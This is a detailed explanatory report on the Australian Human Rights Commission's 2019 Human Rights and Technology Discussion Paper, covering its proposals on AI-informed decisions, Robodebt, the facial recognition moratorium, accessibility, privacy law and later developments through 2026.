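# The Australian Human Rights Commission's 2019 Human Rights and Technology Discussion Paper

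## How the paper came about and what it contained

The Australian Human Rights Commission published the *Human Rights and Technology Discussion Paper* for consultation in December 2019. The paper contained 29 provisional proposals and nine questions about the use of artificial intelligence (AI) to make important decisions about people, and about the accessibility of digital technology to people with disability. It was the middle stage of a project that ran for nearly three years, beginning with an Issues Paper in July 2018 and ending with a Final Report in 2021 that contained 38 recommendations.

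### The Commission and its powers

Parliament set up the Commission in 1986 as Australia's national human rights institution, a public body independent of the government of the day. It inquires into human rights problems, reports on them and handles complaints of discrimination. Someone who believes that an employer or a bank has discriminated against them because of a disability can complain to the Commission, which investigates and tries to help the two sides reach an agreement. If that fails, the complainant has to go to a federal court, because the Commission "is not a court and does not make binding decisions" (Farthing, Howell and colleagues, 2021, *Human Rights and Technology Final Report*). The Commission can recommend laws but cannot make them.

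Its recommendations matter more than that suggests, because Australia has no national human rights act. The country has joined seven core human rights treaties, but Australian courts can generally enforce a treaty right only once a parliament has written it into a statute. Victoria, Queensland and the Australian Capital Territory have their own human rights acts, but these do not cover federal agencies. A person treated unfairly by a federal department's software must therefore rely on a narrower law, such as the law on discrimination, privacy or administrative decisions. Where no law fits, a remedy requires new legislation, and the Commission is the federal body whose job includes pointing out such gaps. Sixteen of the 29 proposals reproduced in the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Human Rights and Technology Project Discussion Paper Submission Form* begin with "The Australian Government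 should".

### From the Issues Paper to the Final Report

Edward Santow, then Human Rights Commissioner, led the project. He launched it on 24 July 2018 with an international conference in Sydney and an Issues Paper. In the paper, the Australian Human Rights Commission took the position that existing human rights standards were adequate and needed to be applied to new technology. This position shaped the rest of the project. The Issues Paper gave examples of technologies that could help or harm, such as drones, which can carry blood to an accident or fire a weapon. It asked the public which problems the project should concentrate on, with written answers due by 2 October 2018.

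On the page introducing its *Discussion Paper* (2019), the Australian Human Rights Commission reported that AI had drawn the strongest response from the community, and that people repeatedly said they had realised others could use their personal information against them. It said AI was already producing unfair decisions in social security, policing and home loans. (Robodebt, the Government's automated scheme for raising welfare debts, was the notorious Australian case.) In the Commission's press release for the launch, *Commission calls for ethical AI* (2019), Santow complained that vulnerable people had become the test subjects for unfinished technology.

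The Commission then narrowed the project to decisions made with AI and to accessible technology, leaving out autonomous weapons, the future of work and social media's effect on democracy. Five civil liberties and privacy groups objected to the narrower scope in a joint submission, Liberty Victoria's *Human Rights and Technology Discussion Paper*. They said the Commission had not taken up points they had made earlier. These included the environmental and social harm caused by making and discarding technology around the world, and Indigenous data sovereignty, the claim of Indigenous peoples to control data about themselves.

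Sources disagree on the day the Discussion Paper came out. Global Government Forum's *Australia sets out proposals to protect public from dangers of emerging tech* (2019) gives 16 December, while the law firm Baker McKenzie gives 17 December. The later date is better supported, since SBS's *Why Australia's peak human rights body is worried about artificial intelligence* puts the launch on a Tuesday, and the 17th was a Tuesday.

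The Discussion Paper came out most of a year late. Under the timetable in the Issues Paper, it was due in early 2019 and the Final Report in early 2020. One likely reason for the delay is that the Commission added a stage the original timetable did not mention, a White Paper in January 2019 on who should lead on AI in Australia.

Comments on the Discussion Paper were due by 10 March 2020, just as the COVID-19 pandemic reached Australia, but the Commission did not enforce the deadline strictly. *Australian Human Rights Commission Human Rights and Technology Discussion Paper* (2020), a submission from the legal advocacy group Public Interest Advocacy Centre, is dated 7 April. RIAA, the association for responsible investors, posted a notice titled *Consultation on Human Rights and Technology* inviting members to a session with Santow on 12 May. Santow's letter presenting the Final Report to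 the Attorney-General is dated 1 March 2021, and the Commission released the report that May, more than a year later than originally planned. Santow was by then about to leave the job, as Biometric Update's *Australian HRC calls for partial facial recognition moratorium, new AI oversight* noted, so it would largely be up to others to persuade the Government to act.

### Who took part

Four partner organisations supported the project with expertise, some money and help in kind: the Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills, the legal information company LexisNexis, and the University of Technology Sydney. The law firm also seconded someone to the Commission. All the partners except the department made submissions to the inquiry.

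An unpaid, twelve-member Expert Reference Group met quarterly to advise on strategy, consultation and recommendations, and its members reviewed the Final Report before publication. Its members in 2018 included Australia's Chief Scientist Alan Finkel, the judge Margaret Beazley, the anthropologist Genevieve Bell and the AI researcher Toby Walsh.

But the group's membership is open to criticism. Five of the twelve members came from the partner organisations, counting the Ambassador for Cyber Affairs, whose post belongs to the foreign affairs department. Nobody on the list held a post in a disability organisation or a trade union, and only one member, Sean Murphy of Cisco, had a job title that mentioned accessibility, although half the project was about accessibility. The Commission would presumably answer that the group only advised. The Commission stated in both the Issues Paper and the Final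 Report that it alone was responsible for the content.

The public consultation reached much further. At the end of the Final Report Farthing and colleagues list every submission whose author agreed to be named, and give the number of confidential ones. Sorting the names gives these totals:

| Consultation | Individuals, alone or jointly | Organisations | Confidential | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
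| Issues Paper (2018) | 41 | 63 | 14 | 118 |
| White Paper (2019) | 18 | 38 | 7 | 63 |
| Discussion Paper (2019–20) | 31 | 67 | 10 | 108 |

Many of the individuals were academics. Organisations that responded to the Discussion Paper included Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Telstra, the Commonwealth Bank, two unions, the federal privacy regulator and its counterparts in Victoria and New South Wales, the Law Council of Australia, and groups such as Blind Citizens Australia and Vision Australia. Google is on the Issues Paper list but not among the named respondents to the Discussion Paper. The totals are a poor measure of public opinion because respondents chose to write in. They also count respondents unevenly, since the five civil liberties groups count as one submission and one of the five also wrote separately.

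Meetings covered some of what the written process missed. The Whitlam Institute's *Human Rights + Technology* records a public session with Santow on 20 March 2019, nine months before the proposals appeared. After they appeared, the Commission held roundtables, and the Final Report's footnotes number them up to 21. The Allens Hub's *Hub roundtable discussion with Australian Human Rights Commission* describes a meeting from this period at which lawyers and people from medicine, social science and computer science discussed topics including AI in health care and facial recognition. Roundtables 17 to 21 supplied much of the Final Report's evidence on how people with disability had fared with technology during the pandemic.

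### What the paper contained

The Discussion Paper was 232 pages long and had four parts. Part A, on regulation in general, proposed a national strategy on new technologies and an inquiry into whether ethical frameworks for technology are effective. Part B, on AI, made up most of the paper and contained sixteen proposals. Part C made one proposal, for an AI Safety Commissioner. Part D made ten proposals on accessible technology.

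The nine questions, lettered A to I, covered points the Commission had not yet decided. Six were in Part B. Biometric Update's *Australian Commission calls for partial facial biometrics moratorium* called them "sets of questions", which is more accurate because the one about testing AI systems in a supervised trial had eight parts. The Final Report kept the four-part structure and distributed its 38 recommendations in much the same way, with one in Part A, twenty in Part B, two in Part C and fifteen in Part D.

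The proposals on AI had three goals. People should use AI in ways that comply with human rights law, minimise harm, and be accountable for how they use it. These goals are hard to disagree with, but they are too general to be much use to an official deciding whether to buy a system. The Final Report made them more testable. Government should obey human rights law when it uses AI and ensure that effective safeguards apply to everyone else's use. Whoever runs a system that could harm individuals should test it before use and monitor it afterwards. A person affected by a decision should receive reasons and be able to challenge it.

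### The proposals on accessible technology

Proposals 20 to 29 dealt with technology that some people cannot use, such as a card reader with a flat touch screen, on which a blind customer cannot find the keys. Governments at every level would commit to technology that meets recognised accessibility standards, and the Australian Government would inquire into how well industry complied with them. Broadcasters would have to provide audio description (a spoken account of what is on the screen) for at least 14 hours a week on each channel, with annual increases, and to caption more programs every year. Standards Australia, the country's main standards body, would write a standard for accessible instructions, and the national broadband network would model a cheaper wholesale rate for people with disability who were short of money. Four proposals on design and training included bringing "human rights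 by design" (considering users' rights from the first stage of development) into government services, university courses and professional education. The last proposal was for a Digital Communication Technology Standard under the Disability Discrimination Act 1992.

That standard was the most far-reaching of the ten. The Act bans discrimination in general terms, and a standard made under it spells out what the ban requires in a particular field. Standards already existed for education, buildings and public transport. Without one for technology, enforcement depended on individual complaints, which Farthing and colleagues said served the purpose poorly. The Commission's conciliation usually ends in a confidential settlement, which may fix one company's website but sets no precedent for other companies.

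Disability groups strongly supported the standard, and Digital Industry Group Inc, an industry body, broadly supported it provided that it drew on existing standards. The Final Report kept the proposal and added that the Attorney-General should consider what further reform the UN disability convention required. It also acknowledged as a weakness that a person with disability would still have to bring the complaint and gather the evidence.

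The Final Report recommended a much weaker audio description quota than the Discussion Paper had proposed. A free-to-air network in Australia has a main channel and up to four secondary ones, so the Discussion Paper's 14 hours a week on each channel could have meant 70 hours. The Final Report recommended 14 hours a week in total across a network's channels, rising to 21 by a date to be settled in consultation. The Commission cited cost and the difficulty of describing live sport, news and rebroadcast foreign programs. The two national broadcasters, the ABC and SBS, had already been providing about 14 hours a week since June 2020, with $2 million each from the Government, so the initial quota would not have required them to do more.

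A legal quota for audio description would still have given viewers some security, since earlier trials had ended without a permanent service. One roundtable participant had stopped watching television after the last trial. By contrast, the Commission strengthened its proposal on captions, recommending that free-to-air networks caption everything on all their channels within five years.

Several other proposals were also stronger in the Final Report. It recommended that the operator of the national broadband network introduce a concessional rate, whereas the Discussion Paper had asked only for economic modelling. It called on professional bodies to introduce mandatory training in human rights by design, which the Discussion Paper had only asked them to "consider". Government agencies would also have to report publicly each year on how they met accessibility standards.

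The Commission kept all ten proposals in some form and added five recommendations. One would extend captioning and audio description rules to streaming services and social media, another called for a review of how to increase both on secondary and specialist channels, and a third would have the broadcasting regulator monitor compliance. The other two were largely a response to the events of 2020. Sign language interpreters had been missing or out of shot at some bushfire and pandemic briefings, so the Commission recommended that governments provide interpreters and that broadcasters keep them on screen. It also asked the agency running the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for disability support, to review its funding of ordinary devices and internet plans. During the pandemic the agency had let participants buy tablets with their funding so that they could use services online.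 That permission expired on 28 February 2021, the day before the Final Report was dated.

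## Which decisions were covered, and the pause on facial recognition

Most of the Discussion Paper's proposals on AI concerned "AI-informed decision making", and in Question A the Commission asked whether it had defined that term well enough for use in regulation. Under the definition in the Commission's submission form, a decision had to have "a legal, or similarly significant, effect for an individual", and AI had to have "materially assisted" in making it. A computer game may contain very sophisticated AI, but it falls outside the definition because it makes no such decision about the player.

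The first element comes from Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have a legal or similarly significant effect. Farthing and colleagues explained this phrase using guidance from the UK's privacy regulator. A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's legal status or rights, such as their access to a social security benefit. It has a similarly significant effect if it affects their circumstances, behaviour or choices to an equivalent degree, as when a website automatically refuses an application for credit.

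The Commission's definition uses Article 22's test of a decision's effect but leaves out the word "solely". The UK regulator reads Article 22 as applying only when no human takes part in the decision. The Commission's definition is much broader because it also covers decisions made by people who rely on AI. The UK Home Office, for example, had a tool that gave visa applicants a risk rating, which played a major role in the outcome and led to more scrutiny of people from certain countries. The Home Office dropped the tool after a legal challenge. The Commission's definition would cover such a tool, even though a rule limited to fully automated decisions might not.

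If a bank's machine learning model rejects a loan applicant, both elements are present. If the model only produces a score and a loan officer makes the decision, Farthing and colleagues say the use of AI will still generally be material, though this depends on the context. They did not say how much weight the officer would have to give the score.

At the other extreme, the Discussion Paper gives the example of an official who types a decision in a word processor developed using AI. The software only records the decision, so its use is not material. The same applies to a judge typing a judgment, even though the judgment has legal effect. But word processors can now summarise documents and draft text, and it is much less clear what the definition implies for a judge who accepts a drafted paragraph of reasons.

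### Robodebt

Robodebt was the hardest case for the definition and the one respondents cared about most. Centrelink, the agency that pays welfare benefits in Australia, calculates payments each fortnight from the income people report, while the tax office records their income for the whole year. Robodebt compared the two sets of records and, where it lacked fortnightly figures, assumed that people had earned their annual income evenly across the year.

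Suppose someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and earns nothing for the other half. She claims benefits only while she is out of work and correctly reports no income. Her income for the year is $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight. The system therefore assigns her $1,000 of income in each of the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing, so she appears to have failed to report $13,000. It then bills her for benefits she was entitled to. Averaging is accurate only for people with steady incomes, which people who move on and off welfare are especially unlikely to have.

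The system treated a discrepancy as evidence of undeclared income and generated the debt notice automatically. By 2017, a parliamentary inquiry had concluded that some of the notices were wrong, but the scheme continued. In November 2019, a few weeks before the Discussion Paper came out, the Government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated this way was not valid.

The Final Report gives the cost as it stood in early 2021. In May 2020 the Government announced that it would refund $721 million to 373,000 people, covering 470,000 debts, or about $1,500 per debt. That November it settled a class action by agreeing to pay another $112 million in compensation and to stop pursuing $398 million in wrongly raised debts. Together these come to about $1.2 billion. In 2025, after a Royal Commission into the scheme, the Government agreed to pay a further $475 million in compensation.

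### Whether the definition covered Robodebt

Robodebt clearly had a legal effect on people, but it is doubtful that it used AI, since its central calculation was a division by 26. The Allens Hub, a research group that the law firm Allens runs with the law school at UNSW Sydney, focused its criticism on this problem. The Discussion Paper had described AI as technologies "exhibiting some characteristics of human intelligence". In the Allens Hub's *AHRC Discussion Paper on Human Rights and Technology* (2020), Lyria Bennett Moses and her co-authors replied that this description includes calculators, because dividing two large numbers takes intelligence, but excludes Robodebt, which had more to do with "human mismanagement and hubris".

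The calculator example is a good one, because an official who divided someone's annual income by 26 on a pocket calculator would make the same mistake as Robodebt. It would be strange if the law's protection depended on which machine did the division. The Allens Hub made a similar point about discrimination. An analyst may look for correlations to discriminate on by running a statistical regression by hand or by using a machine learning system, but only the machine learning system would count as AI.

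The group argued more broadly that the law should govern decisions whatever technology is behind them. The Commission had asked how to make AI-informed decisions respect human rights. The Allens Hub thought it should have asked how to protect human rights as decision-making methods change, which would cover AI and whatever replaces it. It also warned that if people have extra rights when a decision involves AI, they have a reason to argue that AI was involved even when the link is tangential, and agencies have a reason to avoid useful software.

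Farthing and colleagues accepted much of this in the Final Report. They acknowledged that the term "AI" can be ambiguous and misleading, but kept it because it is widely used. They also described AI as a cluster of techniques that includes automation, meaning any system that applies rules to facts automatically. This broader description covers Robodebt, which answers the more embarrassing half of the objection, but it doesn't address the half about the calculator.

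The Commission also declined to propose a statutory definition, reasoning that the law should generally regulate decisions rather than technology. It wrote that creating rights and obligations that depend on whether a decision involved AI would be "problematic". It gave three reasons for not regulating AI as such: its uses are almost limitless, so few general rules would suit them all; the term is too vague for precise drafting; and people are affected by how a technology is used, so dictating the means can hold back innovation for no benefit.

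But several of the Commission's own recommendations do what it called problematic. Recommendations 3 and 10 call for laws requiring government and companies to notify people when they "materially" use AI in certain decisions. Recommendation 8 would guarantee an independent review of any AI-informed administrative decision. These laws would need to define AI. Otherwise, each agency would have to decide for itself whether its system counted. The department behind Robodebt, for example, could have called its system simple arithmetic and not notified anyone. Other recommendations do fit the principle, such as the one making companies liable for their decisions "regardless" of how they make them.

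A duty to disclose AI has to mention AI, so the term needs a careful definition, and better models were available to the Commission. Canada's directive on automated decisions covers technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers", which describes what a system does, regardless of whether it is intelligent. Since 2001, Australia's own Migration Act has allowed the minister to use "computer programs" to make decisions.

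Later Australian policy has mostly gone this way. Ng (2020), a law journal article that opens with Robodebt, discusses automation and AI together, which avoids the need to classify the scheme. The Attorney-General's Department later responded to Robodebt by consulting on "automated decision-making" by government, according to the Human Technology Institute's *HTI submission Use of ADM by Government* (2025). When Parliament amended the Privacy Act in 2024 to make organisations disclose certain automated decisions, it based the duty on the use of a "computer program". Carly Kind, the Privacy Commissioner, discussed the new rules in *Bringing transparency to invisible decisions* (2026), published two days before they were due to start on 10 December. The term "computer program" would cover Robodebt and much simpler software. The Allens Hub was right about this, and the Commission's definition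 has not become law.

### The proposed moratorium

The Commission made an exception to its rule against regulating technologies. In Proposal 11, it proposed a legal moratorium on the use of facial recognition in decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, until the Government had put in place a legal framework with robust human rights protections. In a press release, the Australian Human Rights Commission (2019) described this as a moratorium on "potentially harmful" uses, which is looser than the proposal.

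The proposal would still have allowed many everyday uses. A phone that checks its owner's face against a stored image makes a one-to-one comparison, and a mistake is usually just annoying. One-to-many recognition compares a face with a database to identify someone. This is harder to do accurately, and police use it to look for suspects.

Farthing and colleagues cited an independent review of trials by London's Metropolitan Police in 2018 and 2019. The software produced 42 matches. Officers rejected 16 as not credible and lost four people in the crowd. Of the 22 people they stopped, 14 had been misidentified. The software of the time also tended to make more mistakes with women and people from racial minorities. Access Now, a digital rights group, worried especially about Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people, since developers had few images of them to train on. Collecting more images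 might reduce the errors, but people harmed by the technology have good reason not to help improve it.

These figures are old and the technology has improved, so the objection that facial recognition makes mistakes is weaker than it was. The objection to surveillance does not depend on mistakes, and would be stronger against a camera network that never made any. Access Now argued that this kind of public surveillance was neither necessary nor proportionate to the goal of preventing crime. In favour of the technology, other respondents pointed out that investigators had used it against child exploitation and human trafficking, and to identify people missing after the 2019–20 bushfires.

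Nine named submissions backed a limited moratorium, including those from Access Now, the AI Now Institute, the Castan Centre for Human Rights Law, the law firm Maurice Blackburn and an Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander legal service in Queensland. The Allens Hub was also in favour, at least for law enforcement. This was consistent with its criticism of the definition, because it had always accepted that some technologies should be off limits in particular contexts. It cited reports that Australian police were using Clearview AI without any legislation governing that use. The company had collected three billion photographs from social media. A parliamentary committee had also recently rejected a government bill on matching people's identities, and wanted it redrafted with stronger safeguards.

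Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Herbert Smith Freehills and the Commonwealth Bank opposed even a limited moratorium. They argued that it could create uncertainty and slow the adoption of facial recognition, to the disadvantage of Australian citizens and industry. Herbert Smith Freehills, which was a partner in the project, and the Commonwealth Bank had both told the Commission that they were concerned about mass surveillance, but they disagreed with the remedy. The two technology companies' position became awkward in June 2020, when Amazon stopped police from using its facial recognition software for a year and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to police until there was a national law grounded in human rights. Microsoft's condition was very similar to Proposal 11, but Microsoft could drop it at any time.

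The accounting firm KPMG agreed that facial recognition posed risks to human rights, but questioned whether a limited moratorium would achieve much when the technology was already in use. The proposal covered "use", so in principle organisations would have had to switch off existing systems. But nobody had a list of those systems, and the Commission did not say who would find them or what the penalty would be.

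### What changed in the Final Report

The Commission kept the moratorium as Recommendation 20 and extended it to other biometric technology, meaning systems that identify people from physical characteristics. It also addressed state and territory governments, not only the federal one. Including them was probably the more important change. State forces do most of the policing in Australia, so a federal moratorium alone might have missed the uses that worried people most.

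The Commission also tried to address a weakness in its definition. A camera that only records who attended a protest could discourage people from going, but it may not lead to a decision about any individual, as a camera does when police use it to scan a crowd and decide whom to stop. Recommendation 20 covers significant decisions "or where there is a high risk to human rights", with policing as the main example, which seems to include the protest camera. However, the chapter explaining the recommendation limits the moratorium to decisions affecting legal or similarly significant rights, which seems to exclude it. A government following the advice would have had to choose between the two readings.

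Recommendation 19 called for the legislation that would end the moratorium to expressly protect human rights, and for governments to develop it through in-depth consultation. The Commission thought the legislation should ban uses that could not meet human rights standards. It endorsed guidelines from the Council of Europe, the continent's main human rights organisation, that would prohibit employers, insurers and schools from using software that claims to read people's emotions from their faces.

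A British case shows what such a law would have to settle. South Wales Police scanned the face of Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, in Cardiff in 2017 and probably again at a protest in 2018, although he was not on a watchlist. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the police had acted without lawful authority, because individual officers had too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. The police had also never checked whether the software was biased. Bridges could rely on a right to privacy that British courts enforce, but most Australians had no equivalent right.

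### A right to sue over privacy

Proposal 4 was meant to help fill this gap by creating a statutory right to sue the person or organisation responsible for a serious invasion of privacy. The Privacy Act mostly protects personal information, and people could not use it to sue directly. The new right would also have covered intrusions on someone's body or private space. The Commission repeated the proposal word for word as Recommendation 21.

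The Australian Law Reform Commission had already recommended the idea in 2008 and 2014, as had its New South Wales counterpart in 2009 and its Victorian counterpart in 2010. The federal competition regulator supported it too in 2019, after an inquiry into digital platforms.

Farthing and colleagues list thirteen submissions in favour of the right, including those of three privacy regulators and the Law Council of Australia. Supporters said it would give people a remedy for some of the worst invasions of privacy and make companies more accountable. They also preferred legislation to waiting for judges to develop the law case by case. Opponents and more cautious respondents predicted more litigation and less innovation. The broadcaster SBS was concerned about press freedom, and a medical insurer thought a stronger privacy law could interfere with health care. The last two objections are about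 how to draft the right, since a statute can contain exceptions for journalism or treatment.

In the Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024, Parliament created a right to sue for serious invasions of privacy, which came into force on 10 June 2025. The right covers intrusion on a person's seclusion and misuse of information about them, if that person had a reasonable expectation of privacy. They do not have to prove damage, but the public interest in their privacy must outweigh any competing public interest.

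The Act is narrower than the Human Rights Commission wanted. The Commission had called for a right that covered negligence and was not limited to particular kinds of invasion. The Act covers only intentional or reckless invasions, and only the two kinds that the Law Reform Commission recommended covering in 2014. The Human Rights Commission therefore seems to deserve little of the credit, since it joined a long campaign and Parliament largely followed the Law Reform Commission's design.

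### Facial recognition law in late 2026

Australia has no comparable general law on facial recognition. The Identity Verification Services Act 2023, a successor to the bill that the parliamentary committee rejected, regulates the federal government's face-matching services. It allows one-to-one identity checks but restricts one-to-many searches to protecting people such as undercover officers and witnesses with new identities. It does not govern cameras in shops or on police vans.

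The Privacy Act is still the main law for shops, and it generally requires consent for collecting biometric information, with some exceptions. In 2024 Kind ruled that the hardware chain Bunnings had broken the Act by scanning customers' faces in 63 stores. The Administrative Review Tribunal partly overturned her decision in February 2026. It accepted that Bunnings could scan faces without consent to deal with serious crime and violence in its stores, but found that the company had not properly informed its customers. In August 2026, *Privacy commissioner updates guidance on facial recognition technology in retail spaces* (Dino, 2026) reported that Kind's office had since updated its advice to retailers on consent, the exceptions and governance.

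Bunnings plans to use facial recognition again from early 2027, beginning in South Australia, according to iTnews' *Bunnings to deploy facial recognition from early 2027*. Information Age's *Bunnings to scan shoppers' faces across Australia* (2026) reports that privacy experts quickly warned this would set a dangerous precedent. They have a point, since other retailers can now make the same argument about crime.

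Police in Western Australia went further in June 2026, when they began a trial of live facial recognition from a marked van, using technology from the Japanese company NEC. McConvey (2026), in *Western Australia privacy commissioner not consulted on police facial recognition trial*, reported that they did not consult the state's privacy commissioner beforehand. Burt (2026), in *Western Australia Police criticized for cutting corners on LFR consultation, PIA*, reported that by August both the privacy watchdog and Aboriginal advocates were calling the consultation rushed and inadequate. The federal Privacy Act does not apply to state police, and the new right to sue has exemptions for law enforcement. Recommendation 20 would have barred the trial until legislation was in force to protect the people scanned.

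## Accountability rules for government and business

Apart from the pause on facial recognition, the Discussion Paper's proposals would have let agencies and companies keep using AI to make decisions if they followed certain rules. Two hypothetical cases illustrate how the rules would have worked. In the first, Centrelink uses a machine learning model to find people who have not reported living with a partner, and cancels a woman's payment because the model flagged her. In the second, a bank's model rejects a man's home loan application.

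### Before a government system goes live

Proposal 6, which covered the Government but not the bank, would have protected the woman before Centrelink ran the model on her file. The Government would have had to analyse the system's costs and benefits, including its effect on human rights, and consult the public, especially the people it was most likely to affect. It could then have used the system only if the law expressly provided for it and adequate protections were in place.

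Proposal 6's demand for express legal authority was an obvious response to Robodebt, but it might not have stopped it. Farthing and colleagues cite a section of social security law that already allowed computer programs to make decisions. Such a section lets a computer do what an officer may lawfully do, and no officer could lawfully treat someone's average income as their actual income. To stop Robodebt, Proposal 6 would have had to require Parliament to approve how decisions were made as well as the use of a computer.

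Most respondents preferred an assessment focused on human rights to a general cost-benefit analysis, although KPMG and the Community and Public Sector Union thought a cost-benefit analysis could help. The union and Victoria Legal Aid pointed to Robodebt as a reason for public consultation. Kablamo, a technology company, was one of the few respondents to call consultation impractical or unnecessary.

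The Commission agreed with the majority and, in Recommendation 2, called for legislation requiring a human rights impact assessment before any federal agency used AI to make administrative decisions, such as granting a visa or cancelling a benefit. The agency would consult the public and assess whether the system complied with Australia's human rights obligations, automated discretionary decisions, allowed for human review and had a basis in legislation. Farthing and colleagues cited a 2020 ruling by a court in The Hague that a Dutch tool for detecting welfare fraud breached the right to family and private life. A UN expert had told the court that the Dutch government used the tool mostly in poorer areas and would not disclose its risk model.

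Recommendation 2 was tougher than Proposal 6 because it called for a statute to make the assessment compulsory, whereas Proposal 6 only stated what the Government should do. But it was weaker on express legal authority, which Proposal 6 made a condition of going ahead and Recommendation 2 made one of the things to assess. The Final Report adds that an agency should proceed only if it is sufficiently confident that the system would not breach human rights, which leaves the agency to judge its own project.

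### Being told that AI was involved

Proposal 5 would have required both Centrelink and the bank to tell people when AI had materially contributed to a decision. The other rules depend on this one, since someone who doesn't know a model was used has no reason to ask how it works. The Discussion Paper lists nineteen submissions in general support, including Microsoft's. The Law Council thought the cost could be onerous but did not think this reduced the proposal's value. Digital Industry Group Inc warned of "notice fatigue" if people kept receiving standard notices with no useful information.

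The Final Report split the notice rule in two. Recommendation 3, for government, would cover any administrative decision in which AI is material, however minor the effect, and would require the notice to explain how to challenge the decision. Recommendation 10, for business, keeps the "legal, or similarly significant" threshold and would not require the notice to mention challenges. The Commission also wanted companies to give notice both before and after a decision, where practical. Early notice would give a loan applicant, for example, a chance to try another lender.

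### Who gets an explanation

To learn why the model flagged her, the woman could have demanded two explanations under Proposal 7, one in plain language and a technical one that an expert could check. Both had to contain the reasons for the decision and help her find any grounds for challenging it. But the Australian Human Rights Commission limited this right to people who "would have been entitled to an explanation" if nobody had used AI. The woman would have qualified, because federal law generally gives people a right to reasons for decisions that a tribunal can review, including welfare cancellations.

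The man who was refused credit would not have qualified for an explanation under Proposal 7, because Australian companies rarely have to explain their decisions. Proposal 5 would only have required the bank to tell him that AI had played a part in the refusal. However, if the bank relied on information from his credit file, the Privacy Act requires it to give him certain details of the refusal in writing. These details might help him find a mistake in the file, but they would not show how the model weighed his income or postcode.

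Under Proposal 8, nobody should deploy a system that does not produce reasonable explanations where its decisions could infringe human rights. This applied whether or not the people affected had a right to reasons. Suppose a bank's model gives weight to postcodes, and many people of one ethnic background live in the same few suburbs. The bank's refusals might then amount to indirect racial discrimination, so Proposal 8 could have barred the model if nobody could explain it. The bank would have had to switch to a model it could explain, but it still would not have owed a refused applicant an explanation. The switch would have helped an applicant who sued or complained to a regulator, because there would have been an explanation to find.

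The proposal did not call for legislation, so it is unclear who would have enforced it, and it did not define "reasonable". Amazon Web Services, KPMG and Microsoft wanted to know what the word would require. Telstra and the Australian Academy of Science feared that the rule would inhibit innovation. The legal academics Julia Powles and Will Bateman agreed with its substance but thought it underdeveloped without remedies for people who did not get an explanation. The Actuaries Institute thought that such a rule would be reasonable in any context, with or without AI.

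The Final Report kept both rules for government. Recommendation 6 would have amended the Acts Interpretation Act so that any existing right to reasons covered automated decisions and included a technical explanation on request. A 2018 tax case, *Pintarich*, shows why the law might need to spell this out. An official had used a computer program to generate a letter about a tax debt. Most of the judges held that the letter was not a decision a court could review, because a decision requires "a mental process of reaching a conclusion". An agency could use the same reasoning to argue that a fully automated cancellation is not a decision. Recommendation 6 would have ruled out that argument for the right to reasons. The Commission said only that reform on access to the courts "may be necessary in future".

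Under Recommendation 5, the Government should not make a decision if it cannot generate "reasons or a technical explanation". Read literally, this wording would allow a technical explanation alone, which would be little use to the person affected by the decision. The Allens Hub doubted that technical information would help people much. The information might contain personal data or trade secrets, and both sides would need experts to interpret it, which would make challenging a decision more expensive.

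The Final Report's own example of a good technical explanation supports this worry. The Federal Court relied on four computer scientists to establish how the travel website Trivago recommended offers to consumers. Unlike the competition regulator, someone who has just lost her welfare payment could not afford such a case. Farthing and colleagues mention the idea of the Government providing neutral experts, but it is not among the recommendations.

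There is still a good argument for the technical explanation, because a plain-language one may not give the real reasons. Language models have made this problem worse, since they can write plausible reasons for almost any outcome.

In Question C, the Commission asked whether the law should make technical information easier to get. Recommendation 6 in effect supports this for people with a right to reasons. The Allens Hub preferred to strengthen freedom of information law, because agencies had refused to release code on the grounds that it was commercially valuable. Strengthening that law would also help journalists and researchers.

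### Presuming that an unexplained decision is unlawful

In Question B, the Commission asked whether the law should go further and presume that an AI-informed decision was unlawful if the person responsible for it gave no reasonable explanation. This rebuttable presumption would shift the burden of proof, so Centrelink would have to show that the cancellation was lawful, and the woman would not have to show what was wrong with it.

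Farthing and colleagues list nine submissions in favour, including those from the New South Wales information and privacy regulator and Maurice Blackburn. Eight others opposed the idea or gave it only qualified support, including the Allens Hub's, which made three main objections.

It again objected to giving people extra rights because AI was involved, since this would probably violate the principle of technological neutrality. If a loan officer rejects one applicant without explanation and a model rejects another, only the second would get the extra rights. This is a good objection to the question as the Commission framed it. But a lawyer can cross-examine the loan officer, and can't do the same with a model that its own operator doesn't understand. The law could treat both applicants alike by applying the presumption to any decision that nobody can explain.

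The Allens Hub also could not see a constitutional basis for a law that made private decisions unlawful. The federal Parliament can legislate only on certain subjects, but these include trading and financial corporations, so a law limited to companies would probably have been valid. The harder problem is what "unlawful" would mean. A bank needs no legal authority to refuse a loan, so its refusal is unlawful only if it breaks a particular law, such as the ban on racial discrimination. Question B did not specify which law a court should presume the bank had broken.

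Finally, the Allens Hub thought the presumption would add little where the law already required reasons, since courts look unfavourably on decisions that lack them. This is less convincing, because even a sympathetic court would normally expect the woman to show that the agency had made a legal error. The presumption would have moved that burden to the agency, which has the records.

The Commission did not adopt the presumption. Recommendation 13 deals instead with companies that a court or regulator has ordered to produce information. A company would have to comply even if its technology made that difficult. If it failed to comply because of the technology, the court could draw an adverse inference, making a ruling against the company more likely. The man could rely on this if he sued for discrimination and the bank could not show how its model had used his postcode, but he would still need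 enough evidence to start a case. The rule avoids most of the Allens Hub's objections because it would apply to any technology and would not create a new kind of unlawfulness.

### Liability and human review

If a bank bought its model from a software company, a customer challenging a decision might not know whom to sue. Proposal 10 would have created a rebuttable presumption that whoever deployed a system was legally liable for its use. The customer could then sue the bank, and the bank could pursue its supplier. Microsoft thought existing law already dealt with liability. The Final Report's footnotes list Amazon Web Services as both a supporter and an opponent. Recommendation 11 of that report placed liability on whoever was responsible for the decision, which is closer to the usual legal rule. The Commission conceded that existing law would probably settle most such disputes.

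In Question D, the Commission asked how the law should require or encourage human intervention. The Commonwealth Bank and the Actuaries Institute pointed out that people can introduce errors as well as correct them. The Allens Hub wanted a human to reconsider any decision that someone challenged. The Commission took a similar approach for government in Recommendation 8, which would guarantee merits review of AI-informed administrative decisions. In merits review, a tribunal can replace a bad decision with a better one.

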